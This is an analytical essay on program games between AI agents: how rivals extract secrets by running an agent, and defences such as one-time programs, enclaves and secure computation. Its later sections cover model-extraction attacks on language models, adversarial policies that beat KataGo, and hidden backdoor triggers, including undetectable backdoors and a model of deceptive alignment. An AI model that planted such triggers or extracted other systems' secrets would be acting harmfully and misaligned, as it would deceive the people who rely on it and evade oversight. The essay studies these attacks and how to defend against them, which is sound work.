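Choosing moves with a secret pseudorandom function fails badly in a program game if a rival can run the agent first. In matching pennies, Alice's agent and Bob's program each choose heads or tails, and Bob wins a penny from Alice if they match. Bob writes a program that always plays heads and runs Alice's agent on it. If the agent plays tails, he changes a comment in his program and tries again. Each altered file gets a new pseudorandom move, so an attempt works half the time and he needs two on average. The chance that he needs more than 20 is about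 one in a million. Alice should have broken even, but she loses every game, although the key is still secret and Bob never has to predict the function.

If the agent ignored comments, Bob could rename a variable or add a useless line. He could rewrite a program in endless ways without changing what it does, and no algorithm recognises every such rewrite.

The repair is to draw fresh coins after both players have submitted their programs, in such a way that neither can control the result:

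1. Alice chooses a long random string a and publishes its hash, which fixes a without showing it.
2. Bob sends a random string b of the same length.
3. Alice's agent combines a and b bit by bit, and uses the result as its coins.
4. After both players have moved, Alice reveals a, and Bob checks it against the hash. If he has a copy of the agent, he can also run it on the same coins and confirm the move.

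Alice can't bias the coins, because she chose a before she saw b. Bob can't keep trying for a better draw, because his program is already fixed. If Alice refuses to reveal a, she forfeits the game.

Bob's program must not receive the combined coins before it moves, because it could then run its own copy of Alice's agent on them and predict her move. For the same reason, the shared random numbers that help agents coordinate in Cooper and colleagues' scheme are unsuitable for matching pennies.

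Fresh coins also solve the password problem, because a simulation would show only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely. The 2024 paper proves more generally that when an agent needs some privacy, society can do better if simulators learn only the probabilities. An owner can combine the two approaches by having the agent use fresh coins for the password but none to decide whether to be honest. A rival who runs the agent on many different coins then always sees the same decision about honesty.

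### What queries can teach

Computer scientists call a policy *learnable* from queries if some method can work it out just by running the program. No obfuscator can hide such a policy, because the obfuscated program gives the same outputs as the original.

Thresholds are the simplest case. If the seller agent also took a quantity from 1 to 1,024 and had a separate reserve for each one, a buyer could find all the reserves in 10,240 runs. If an agent quoted a price by adding up 50 weighted features, a buyer could find all the weights in 51 runs. When there is no pattern to exploit, the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the seller agent had five inputs with 1,024 possible values each besides the price, and an unrelated reserve for every combination, finding all the reserves would take about 10<sup>16</sup> runs, or more than 350 years at a million runs a second.

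At the other extreme, some functions can't be learned from any feasible number of queries, such as a pseudorandom function with a hidden key. But even an unlearnable policy gives its owner limited protection, because a rival can still run the agent on the situations that matter for the rival's own deal. The agent's behaviour stays hidden only on inputs the rival never thinks to try, which could include a secret trigger.

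### Recovering a neural network from its answers

Most agents worth protecting contain neural networks, and a rival can learn small ones by running them. According to the short history in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the first work on extracting models dates from 1991, and by 2020 attackers could copy some simple networks exactly.

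Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to commercial systems in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered one complete layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage language models, up to symmetries that don't affect the output. They estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack did not recover the other layers.

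Those attacks used more than the model's final answer. An agent that only says yes or no is a harder target, closer to what cryptographers call the hard-label setting, in which the attacker sees only the category that the network chooses. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to recover trained networks with several hidden layers in this setting without any inside information. Their networks sort small images of digits or clothing into ten categories, and each hidden unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. The attack works as follows:

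1. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them, which leads to a point on the boundary between the labels.
2. The attacker moves along the boundary. It is flat until some hidden unit switches on or off, and there it bends.
3. The attacker collects many bends, 20,000 for a network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for one with six.
4. Bends caused by the same unit fit together, and together they determine the unit's weights except for their overall sign.
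5. The direction of the boundary on each side of the bends shows which sign is right. This step needs no new queries.
6. The attacker repeats steps 4 and 5 for the next layer.

Ito and colleagues recovered every hidden unit except those that are never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, not images, so the figures do not directly measure how often the copies would match the originals in normal use.

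The networks are tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, or roughly 14,000 weights, but the attack took about 5.3 billion queries for four layers and 106 billion for six. An attacker who has to query the owner's server, at a thousand answers a second, would need two months for the smaller network and more than three years for the larger one. On the attacker's own machine, at a million runs a second, the same attacks would take about 90 minutes and 29 hours. Obfuscated code is much slower than ordinary code, though. If each run took a second, even the smaller network would need 169 years of computing, which the attacker could divide among many machines.

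The attack also assumes that the attacker can submit any numbers as inputs, that the network calculates very precisely, and that the attacker knows how many layers and units it has. Liu, Ma and colleagues removed the last assumption for convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. They recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, using only a few extra queries.

For networks like these, iO still hides the order of the hidden units, but queries reveal almost everything else about the weights. No one has shown anything similar for a large language model, which has many billions of weights.

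### Negotiators that give away their limits

A rival facing a language model that negotiates wants the private limit in the model's instructions, and rarely needs the model's weights to get it. The model may reveal the limit in its output.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models in negotiations on someone's behalf, such as asking for a refund or selling a bicycle. Each model played up to 1,435 scenarios against a counterparty that followed a fixed script, which made the effect of each disclosure measurable. Depending on the model, the agent revealed its owner's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. To measure how much this hurts the owner, Liu took a simple rule-based agent that earned 70% of the best possible gain and added one sentence stating its limit. Its gain fell to zero, because the scripted counterparty then offered exactly the limit and never moved. The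 loss would be smaller against a current language model, which often fails to exploit a limit it knows.

Leakage figures deserve some caution. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier negotiation experiment and traced most of the leakage to bugs.

Offline copies make even rare leaks dangerous. Suppose an agent reveals its limit in 2% of negotiations, as the model with the lowest leak rate did in Liu's test, and that leaks are independent across runs. A rival who runs the negotiation 228 times has a 99% chance of seeing the limit at least once. At a 10% leak rate, 44 runs are enough.

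An agent can also reveal its limit without mentioning it. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations in which an agent with a secret budget between $2,000 and $8,000 raised its offers step by step. Three machine-learning models given only the course of the negotiation estimated the budget to within about $300 in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the average would succeed about 10% of the time. When the agent added random noise to its offers, the models' success rate fell to between 33% and 40%, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%.

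Rani's eavesdropper only watches, and the defence would fail against a rival with a copy of the agent. The noise shrinks to zero by the final round, when the offer formula reaches the full budget. A rival could run the agent once, reject every offer before the last, and learn the exact budget.

### Is it harmless if rivals know the policy?

But if Alice's program is part of a program equilibrium, running it won't help Bob improve on his own equilibrium program, because no better program exists. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that picks each move at random with equal probability can publish its policy without losing anything.

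Poker gives some experimental support. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that studies its opponent's earlier hands for weaknesses to exploit. The agent won significantly more against flawed hand-written strategies but only stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies.

Even in equilibrium, the argument has a small gap. Bob can't improve his own payoff, but he might find a program that leaves it unchanged and lowers Alice's. This is impossible in a zero-sum game. In other games, Alice should make sure that every program that is best for Bob is also acceptable to her. The ε-grounded FairBot with ε at exactly 1/2 fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma, since Bob gets the same payoff whether he cooperates or defects.

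The larger exceptions come from private information, mistakes, and uses of the knowledge outside the game. The seller agent illustrates private information. An equilibrium for a market with many possible sellers specifies what each type of seller would do, and publishing that whole plan would be harmless because buyers already expect it. But a buyer with a copy of one seller's agent learns which type of seller it is facing, and this costs the seller the 250.

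No one can compute perfect play in a complex game, so any real agent falls short of equilibrium and makes mistakes that a rival may exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed how much a rival can gain from this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. Their attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any board position but could not see its weights, much like a rival with an obfuscated copy.

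Researchers trained a new program by having it play KataGo repeatedly. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into a blunder that lets the program capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer.

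Wang and colleagues' attack would have needed more computation if KataGo had been perfectly obfuscated. They could see the network's probabilities for each possible move, while an obfuscated agent would show only the move it chose. One version of their method already predicts each reply by running the whole program, but the computation it needs rises in proportion to how far KataGo searches ahead. They also trained against older versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones, and an owner who releases every update as a new file lets a rival do the same.

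Fixing one mistake may leave others. KataGo's developers trained it to avoid the blunder, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found a new attack that beat a strengthened version in 91% of games at a moderate search setting. The attack makes KataGo repeatedly give away two stones.

The last exception applies even to an agent that plays perfectly, because its rival may use what it learns elsewhere. Take the seller who replaced the real reserve of 400 with a threshold of 712. A buyer who finds the 712 can't get a lower price from this agent, but a buyer who also knows how the owner chose it can work back to a cost of about 400. A competitor could use that figure to set its own prices, and a buyer could use it to decide whether to approach the supplier directly.

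Each new version of the agent reveals more. Suppose the owner puts the real reserve in the agent after all and sends out an updated copy every month. iO hides how each copy computes its reserve, but a buyer can still compare one month's reserve with the next. If the price of diesel rises 10%, nothing else changes, and the reserve goes from 400 to 404, then about 40 of the original 400 was probably fuel.

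## Limiting how often, and on what terms, a rival can run the agent

An obfuscated program cannot limit how often a rival runs it. Suppose Alice writes "stop after three runs" into her agent and obfuscates the file. The program has to store its count on Bob's machine, so Bob can erase the count or start again from a spare copy of the file. One easy method, mentioned in Matthew Green's blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022), is to run the program in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and restore a saved snapshot after each run. Better obfuscation doesn't help, because Bob can copy a file without understanding it.

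A limit would be valuable even if it allowed a few runs. The buyer in the earlier example values an item at 900, thinks every reserve price from 1 to 1,024 is equally likely, and can make one final offer. With one trial run, the buyer does best to test 300, then offer 300 if the agent accepts and 600 if it doesn't. More trial runs let the buyer choose among more offers.

| Trial runs | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
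|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 197.8 | 98.7 | 296.4 |
| 1 | 263.7 | 87.6 | 351.3 |
| 2 | 316.4 | 62.9 | 379.3 |
| 3 | 351.6 | 38.7 | 390.2 |
| 10 | 395.1 | 0 | 395.1 |

A single trial run yields more than half of the extra gains from trade that unlimited runs would, and the seller loses about 11 points instead of all 98.7.

To enforce such a limit, Alice has to keep the count where Bob can't reset it. Vitalik suggests using blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, to store whatever an obfuscated program can't store itself. For example, Bob could record a hash of each input on the ledger, and Alice's program could require proof that the input is among his first three entries. This works only if Bob can't fake the ledger, and it requires him to be online for every run.

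### One-time programs

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *One-Time Programs*, showed how to limit runs offline with a very simple piece of hardware. A *one-time memory* holds two keys. It gives the user whichever one they ask for and never releases the other. The rest is ordinary software, built with a technique by the computer scientist Andrew Yao called a *garbled circuit*. For the seller agent with the reserve of 400, it would work like this:

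1. Alice writes the agent as a chain of nine logic gates that reads the offer as ten binary digits. The wiring is the same for every possible reserve, and only what the gates do differs.
2. She picks two random keys for every wire, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1.
3. For each gate she encrypts the four possible results. Someone who has one key for each of the gate's two inputs can decrypt just one result, which is a key for the gate's output wire.
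4. She puts the two keys for each digit of the offer into a one-time memory, and sends Bob the ten memories and the 36 encrypted results.
5. Bob chooses an offer, takes one key from each memory, and decrypts gate after gate until he reaches "accept" or "reject".

Bob learns one answer and the size of the program. He can copy the software, but he can't test a second offer because he can no longer get the key for it. Alice can allow three runs by sending three packages with fresh keys.

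Bob can study the garbled circuit before he settles on an offer, so in the security proof, the simulator that imitates his view has to produce a fake circuit before the answer is available. To make the proof work, Goldwasser and colleagues mask the answer with random bits, one from each memory, which Bob receives whichever key he takes. The simulator can then set the last bit after Bob has fixed his whole input.

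The hardware assumptions are modest. A memory must not leak a key it hasn't released, and Bob must not be able to reset the bit that marks the memory as used. The main drawback is size, because Alice has to garble every step of the agent's longest possible run. At 128 bits per encrypted result, an agent that needs a billion gates would take 64 gigabytes per run.

In 2022 Green did not know of anyone who had built such memories. His research group tried to make them from the *counter lockboxes* that phones and cloud services already contain. A lockbox stores a key under a password and erases it after too many wrong guesses. Alice could put one key in a lockbox with the password 0 and the other in a lockbox with the password 1, allow one guess each, and shuffle them. Bob is supposed to try the same password on both, which gets him the key he wants. He can cheat by trying 0 on the first lockbox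 and, if it opens, 1 on the second, which gets him both keys half the time. On the seller agent he would typically get both keys for five of the ten digits, enough to test 32 offers. Green's proposed repair starts by spreading each memory over many more lockboxes, for example 80.

Run limits also conflict with the cooperation schemes that rely on simulation. When two ε-grounded FairBots meet with ε = 0.1, the chain of simulations must be allowed 44 runs to have a 99% chance of finishing. Half of those are runs of Alice's program, so she would have to let Bob run it about 22 times, and he could use ten of those runs to find a secret threshold like the seller's.

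### Quantum states that a measurement uses up

Quantum states can't replace the memories for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, even though an unknown quantum state generally can't be copied. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack, which goes back to Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila. Bob runs the program on a quantum computer and measures only the answer. Because the answer was certain in advance, measuring it doesn't disturb the state. He then runs the computation backwards, recovers the original state and tries another input. Ten rounds would give him the seller's reserve.

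Randomised programs are more promising, because measuring an unpredictable output does disturb the state. Gunn and Movassagh (2024), in *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, use this as follows:

1. Alice gives Bob an obfuscated program that contains her agent and answers only if the input carries a valid signature.
2. To allow one run, she also sends him a small quantum state for each bit of the input. Each state combines all the members of a secret set of strings.
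3. To sign a 0, Bob measures the state in one way and gets a string from the secret set. To sign a 1, he measures it in a different way and gets a string from a related set. Either measurement uses up the state.
4. The program checks the signature, hashes it together with the input, and uses the result as the agent's random choices.

The quantum part doesn't grow with the size of the agent, so a small quantum device could protect a large language model. Under the theorem, Bob has only a negligible chance of obtaining two different outputs if the obfuscation is perfect and each possible output is extremely unlikely for every input.

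Gupte and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for all randomised functions, also with idealised obfuscation. Bob can do no better than someone who may query the function repeatedly but is cut off once they learn about a second input. This guarantee is very weak for some functions. Gupte and colleagues construct one whose output looks highly random after a single query, but whose one-time program leaks the whole function.

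Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out a further limit in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, and it matters more for agents. If the input fixes some fact about the output, Bob can extract that fact for many inputs. Suppose the seller agent added a long random receipt number to every answer. Its outputs would be unpredictable enough for Gunn and Movassagh's theorem to apply, but the offer would still determine whether the answer was "accept" or "reject", so Bob could still find the reserve. He could also find the reserve of a language model that words its refusals differently every time but never accepts less than 400.

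*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a program that remembers earlier steps and runs for at most k steps. With such a program, a buyer could not return to an earlier point in a negotiation and try a different reply. Alice prepares the program once, and its size hardly grows with k. The proof also relies on an idealised model, and the buyer needs hardware that can store quantum states until they are used.

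### Processors that keep the count

Many processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a protected area whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can also sign a report of which code it has loaded, which is called *attestation*. Alice could check the report, send her agent in encrypted form, and have the enclave answer three queries and then stop. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (Zhao et al., 2019) builds one-time programs this way. In one version the enclave enforces the limit itself, and in another it acts as the one-time memory for a garbled circuit. The first version is faster when Alice's input is small and Bob's is large, and the second is faster when the reverse is true.

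The count is hard to protect when the machine is off. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (*TEE Is Not a Healer*, 2025) note that someone can then replace an enclave's saved data with an older version undetected. Bob could copy the data when the count is zero and restore it after every three runs. To prevent this, Alice needs either a hardware counter that only goes up or a group of other machines that store the latest value.

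Researchers have also broken the enclaves themselves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between the processor and its memory. Both work because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also undermines the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, where an agent built on a large language model would probably run. AMD said in a 2025 notice about the attack that it planned no fix because its protection doesn't cover physical attacks.

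*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar device to discard data on its way to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The paper doesn't discuss run counters, but a counter whose updates never reach memory would stay at zero.

Some attacks need only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) shows how the software that manages a cloud server can read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

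These attacks matter a lot here because Bob would own the machine. Alice would be safer if the enclave were in a guarded data centre that neither of them controls, where Bob couldn't attach a device. But she would then have to trust the company that runs the data centre as well as the chip's manufacturer.

*Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses quantum states to make one-time memories out of hardware that Bob can reset but can't send quantum queries to. These memories would work for deterministic agents like the seller.

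### Playing the game inside a joint computation

Alice and Bob can avoid exchanging programs at all. In *secure two-party computation*, two parties compute a result from their private inputs, and each learns only the result. A neutral party that inspected both programs could do the same job, but both sides would have to trust it. For a program game, the protocol could go as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a public circuit that takes two programs, runs each with the other as input for a fixed number of steps, and outputs both moves.
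2. Alice garbles the circuit and sends it to Bob with the keys for her own program's bits.
3. For each bit of his program, Bob gets the matching key by *oblivious transfer*, a protocol in which he receives one of two keys and Alice can't tell which.
4. Bob evaluates the circuit and tells Alice the result.

Oblivious transfer replaces the one-time memories, and Alice garbles a new circuit for each play, so Bob gains nothing by copying an old one. The two sides must exchange messages every time. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) points out that a version without this exchange is impossible in software, because Bob could copy the software. The simple protocol above assumes that both sides follow its steps. To prevent cheating, each side can add zero-knowledge proofs that it has done so.

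This approach makes possible the cooperation schemes that obfuscation rules out. Inside the circuit, each program receives the other's unobfuscated code, so CliqueBot can compare it with its own and FairBot can search for a proof. A long search would make the circuit enormous, however.

Bob learns at most one bit about Alice's agent from her move in each play, since she can only cooperate or defect. His own move can give him a second bit. For example, he could learn whether her agent's threshold is above 512 by having his program inspect hers and cooperate only if it is. At two bits per play, copying out a one-megabyte agent would take four million plays, but ten plays are enough to find a threshold between 1 and 1,024. Alice has to take part in each of those plays, and Bob has to choose his moves for the information they give him instead of the payoff.

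### When one side quits early

In the protocol above, Bob sees the result before Alice does and can disconnect without telling her. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that no two-party protocol can guarantee, for every kind of computation, that either both sides get the result or neither does.

How much Bob gains by quitting depends on what happens afterward. Suppose both players defect if the computation breaks off, so each gets 1. Bob then gains by quitting only if the result has him cooperating and Alice defecting, which would give him 0. If each player first puts down a deposit worth more than one point and loses it by quitting, Bob has no reason to quit.

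If the computation finds that both players should cooperate, Bob could also report this to Alice, wait for her to cooperate, and then defect. To prevent this, the circuit can output a single order with both players' signatures, which an escrow service carries out. Bob could still hold back the signed order until he sees whether prices move in his favour, so it should expire quickly.

Bob can also collect information by quitting partway through a play. If he blames a bad connection and asks to start again, he has already learned something about Alice's agent, so she should count every interrupted play toward his limit.

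### Disclosure to partners who meet a condition

Sometimes two agents can only reach a good deal if they share private information. In the commitment games of DiGiovanni and Clifton, each player submits a device that reads the others' devices and makes two decisions: whom to tell its owner's private information, and what move to play. In the equilibrium they construct, a device does the following:

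1. It compares every other device with the agreed one.
2. It discloses its owner's information only to players whose devices match.
3. If all the devices match, it plays the agreed moves, which can depend on everyone's information.
4. If one player's device differs, the others share information among themselves, keep it from that player, and play the moves that hold the player's payoff down as far as possible.

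DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as the punishment would. These include the efficient ones, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. If players can make commitments but can't verifiably disclose their information, an agreement must also give nobody a reason to lie about it. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this requirement can make efficiency impossible in bargaining between a buyer and a seller.

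For the buyer who values the item at 900, the devices could disclose the reserve and split the gain evenly. Every worthwhile sale would go ahead, and each side would average 197.5. With a blind final offer, the buyer would get almost exactly the same amount, but the seller would get half as much.

But the buyer still learns the reserve, and no device can make the buyer forget it before the next negotiation. A joint computation that outputs only the price wouldn't help much, because a buyer who values the item at 900, pays 650 and knows the pricing rule can work out that the reserve was 400.

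DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version in which programs run each other instead of comparing text. In this version, a player can gain at most u((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1) by deviating, where u is the largest payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01 and u = 3, this is about 0.06. One of their suggestions for sharing source code without revealing private information is a secure box in which copies of the agents inspect each other's code and report only the agreed outputs. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. Secure multiparty computation might do the same without a physical box.

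### Messages that open only for someone with a proof

Witness encryption, which locks a message to a statement instead of a key, could let Alice disclose something on a condition and then go offline:

1. Bob publishes an encrypted copy of his program, which commits him to that program without showing it.
2. Alice encrypts her secret under the statement "the program inside Bob's encrypted copy meets my condition".
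3. Bob opens the message with a *witness*, which here is his program and the random choices that he made when he encrypted it.

If Bob's program doesn't meet the condition, the statement is false and the message stays hidden. The message could be a reserve price, or it could be the key to an obfuscated agent, so that only acceptable partners can run the agent. Bob has to be able to prove the condition, and the game has to make him submit the program he committed to.

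In step 1, Bob should not publish a hash of his program instead. A hash is shorter than a program, so some acceptable program almost certainly has the same hash as his. The statement would then be true even though nobody could find that program, and the basic definition of witness encryption protects a message only when the statement is false.

Until recently, the schemes were too large to be practical. *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs* (Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues, February 2026) estimated that one encrypted message would take hundreds of terabytes at 100-bit security, the level at which an attack needs about 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Torpey (2026), in *Stanford Professor's Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous*, reports that in November David Tse, Nikhil Vanjani and Psi Vesely published a preprint called Praxis that reduces this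 to 7.88 GiB, which Bob could download in about 11 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

The main version of Praxis depends on Groth16, a proof system that needs someone to run a trusted setup. Anyone who ran the setup and kept its secret data could open every message made with it, so neither Alice nor Bob should run it alone. A large quantum computer could break the scheme, its 100-bit security is below the usual target of 128, and Tse and his colleagues have not released an official implementation. The scheme is also very new, and young designs in this field often fail. *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, August 2026) presented the first attacks on some earlier candidates and confirmed that the attacks work in practice.

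### Keeping the agent on its owner's server

A simple alternative to all of these methods is for Alice to keep her agent on her own server and answer three queries from each rival. This gives her full control, but Gunn and Movassagh point out that every query needs a connection and that she has to keep the service running.

| Method | What the rival can still learn | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
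| One-time memories | One answer per package | The memory devices |
| Quantum one-time programs | One random output, plus whatever each input fixes about the output | The obfuscator |
| Enclave with a counter | As many answers as the counter allows | The chip, its maker and whoever can reach the machine |
| Secure two-party computation | The outcome of each play | The protocol, and an escrow service if a player might quit |
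| Conditional disclosure | The disclosed secret, if the rival meets the condition | Whatever checks the condition |
| Owner's server | As many answers as the owner gives | The owner, from the rival's side |

The server is the best choice for the seller agent. The owner can count queries without special hardware, and can slow down or refuse a buyer who seems to be searching for the reserve price.

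The server works less well in a program game, because the input to Alice's agent is Bob's program. Bob would have to send her his program, which she could then run as often as she liked. He also couldn't be sure that the agent answering his queries is the one that will play, since Alice knows which requests are only tests. Two rivals in this position would do better with secure two-party computation, which treats them equally and needs no special chips. However, both have to be online for every play, and the circuit has to cover every step of both programs.

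None of these limits works if a rival can pose as several buyers. If the owner allows each buyer one trial run, ten buyers who share their results, or one buyer with ten accounts, can find the reserve exactly. The owner has to check who the buyers are or change the reserve often enough that earlier answers go out of date.

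## Hidden triggers and proofs about code that cannot be read

Obfuscation hides a dishonest agent's code as well as an honest one's. Suppose Alice gives Bob an obfuscated agent, and it cooperates every time he runs it. The agent may still contain a *hidden trigger*, a rare input known to Alice that makes it behave differently. Bob can't read the code, so he has to base his trust in the agent on tests and whatever Alice can prove about it.

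### How much testing can rule out

An agent can read k bits and cooperate on every input except a single secret one. A random test hits that input with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>, so the agent passes q independent tests with probability (1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup>)<sup>q</sup>, or about 1 − q/2<sup>k</sup> when q is much smaller than 2<sup>k</sup>.

| Length of the input in bits | Chance that a billion random tests find the trigger | Time to try every input at a million runs a second |
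|---|---|---|
| 20 | Almost certain | 1 second |
| 40 | 1 in 1,100 | 13 days |
| 64 | 1 in 18 billion | 585,000 years |
| 128 | 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> years |

The seller agent can't hide a trigger, because a buyer can try all 1,024 offers. An agent that reads messages or other people's programs has far too many possible inputs for a buyer to try them all.

Reading the file doesn't help Bob if Alice has used iO. The secret 128-bit coupon code in the earlier example triggered a discount, but Alice could make it trigger a betrayal instead. In either case, Bob can't tell whether the trigger is there unless someone could feasibly find it from the plain source.

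Boyle and colleagues extend the halving search from that example to polynomially many triggers. At each step, Bob's ability to tell the files apart may split between the two halves of the inputs. Because the triggers split too, at least one half keeps about as much of that ability per trigger as before. The search continues in such halves until it reaches a single input.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

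Bob might settle for less than finding the trigger in advance. He could check each input as it comes in and refuse to act on the agent's answer if the input looks like a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. They call the altered program *backdoored*, and both versions answer 0 or 1 on n-bit inputs:

1. Alice chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
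2. The rules draw a trigger x* at random from D.
3. Alice chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether Bob receives f with a random input or f* with x*. He sees the function's complete code, can draw more inputs from D, and has to say which pair he holds.

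The class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every Alice, including one who knows the strategy.

Step 2 is essential because if Alice could pick x* herself, she would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original. She must also choose f before she sees x*. Otherwise she could pick an f that already behaves unusually at x* and produce f* by removing that behavior.

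If Bob has unlimited computing time, the best confidence he can reach is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ hides a constant factor. Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Bob's strategy is to learn what a normal function would do:

1. He draws about 1/(5ε) inputs and labels them with the function he received.
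2. He fits a new function from the class to these examples and uses it to predict the answer on the suspect input.
3. He repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.
4. If the vote disagrees with the function he received, he reports a trigger.

The sample is small enough that, at least four times in five, it contains no input on which f and f* differ, so most votes reflect the original. Bob's confidence approaches certainty when ε is much smaller than 1/d, so a rarer trigger is easier to catch this way, although harder to find by testing. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center, where the paper was written.

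The general version of this strategy takes exponential time, but it is fast for any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. Some classes, such as decision trees, have an even quicker defence. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input needs 30 or more checks with probability at most 1,000/2<sup>30</sup>, about one in a million. When D is uniform, a rare exception has to sit at the end of a long path, so Bob can flag inputs that need unusually many checks.

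Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, so there is no fast defence for programs in general. In their proof, f and f* differ on exactly one of the 2<sup>n</sup> inputs. Even with the whole code and the input on which f* misbehaves, Bob does only negligibly better than guessing which function he has.

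Bob does see the answer, though. The original function in the proof is pseudorandom, so neither 0 nor 1 looks wrong on any input. But if Bob expects an agent to cooperate and sees it defect, he knows something is wrong. The theorem matters more when Bob can't work out the correct answer himself, such as when an agent values a company for him.

Looking for unusual activity inside the code can also fail. Christiano and colleagues describe an example by Thomas Read in which two logical formulas disagree on a single input. On random inputs, every gate of the altered formula still receives each combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time.

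The game is a model of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it notices that training is over. ARC warns that the model is loose, because the game draws the trigger at random and a real system's trigger would not be random. Alice also picks her own trigger, which makes her stronger than the attacker in the game. The successful defences may therefore not stop her, but the impossibility result still applies.

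### Triggers in neural networks

Christiano and colleagues also summarise two earlier theorems about finding a trigger without being shown a suspect input. In one, a defender who can only run the model can't feasibly find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. In the other, a defender who sees all the weights of certain simple networks can't feasibly tell an altered network from an honest one.

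*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. The person who trains such a network can secretly keep the ability to find, for any input, a very different one that the network treats almost identically. Honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without the trainer's secret can feasibly find one. Even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing time has only a small advantage over guessing when telling the altered network from an honest one, and that advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

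*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that enter a network only through the labels of poisoned training data. A training procedure that can install such a trigger is also a method for learning it, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and reconstruct the rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was hard. This result gives Bob little protection, because Alice writes the whole agent and doesn't have to rely on labels.

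Bob can sometimes make a trigger harmless without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, for y − u, and then for the sum of the two results, in which u cancels out. At least one of the three answers is wrong in about 39% of attempts, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer removes nearly all the errors.

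Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a family that includes shallow decision trees. Their methods only require running the model, so they would also work on an obfuscated file. Bob could use them on an agent that quotes prices by adding up weighted features. They would not work on an agent whose move depends on another program's code, because moves in a program game have no such regular pattern.

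### When a trigger matters in a program game

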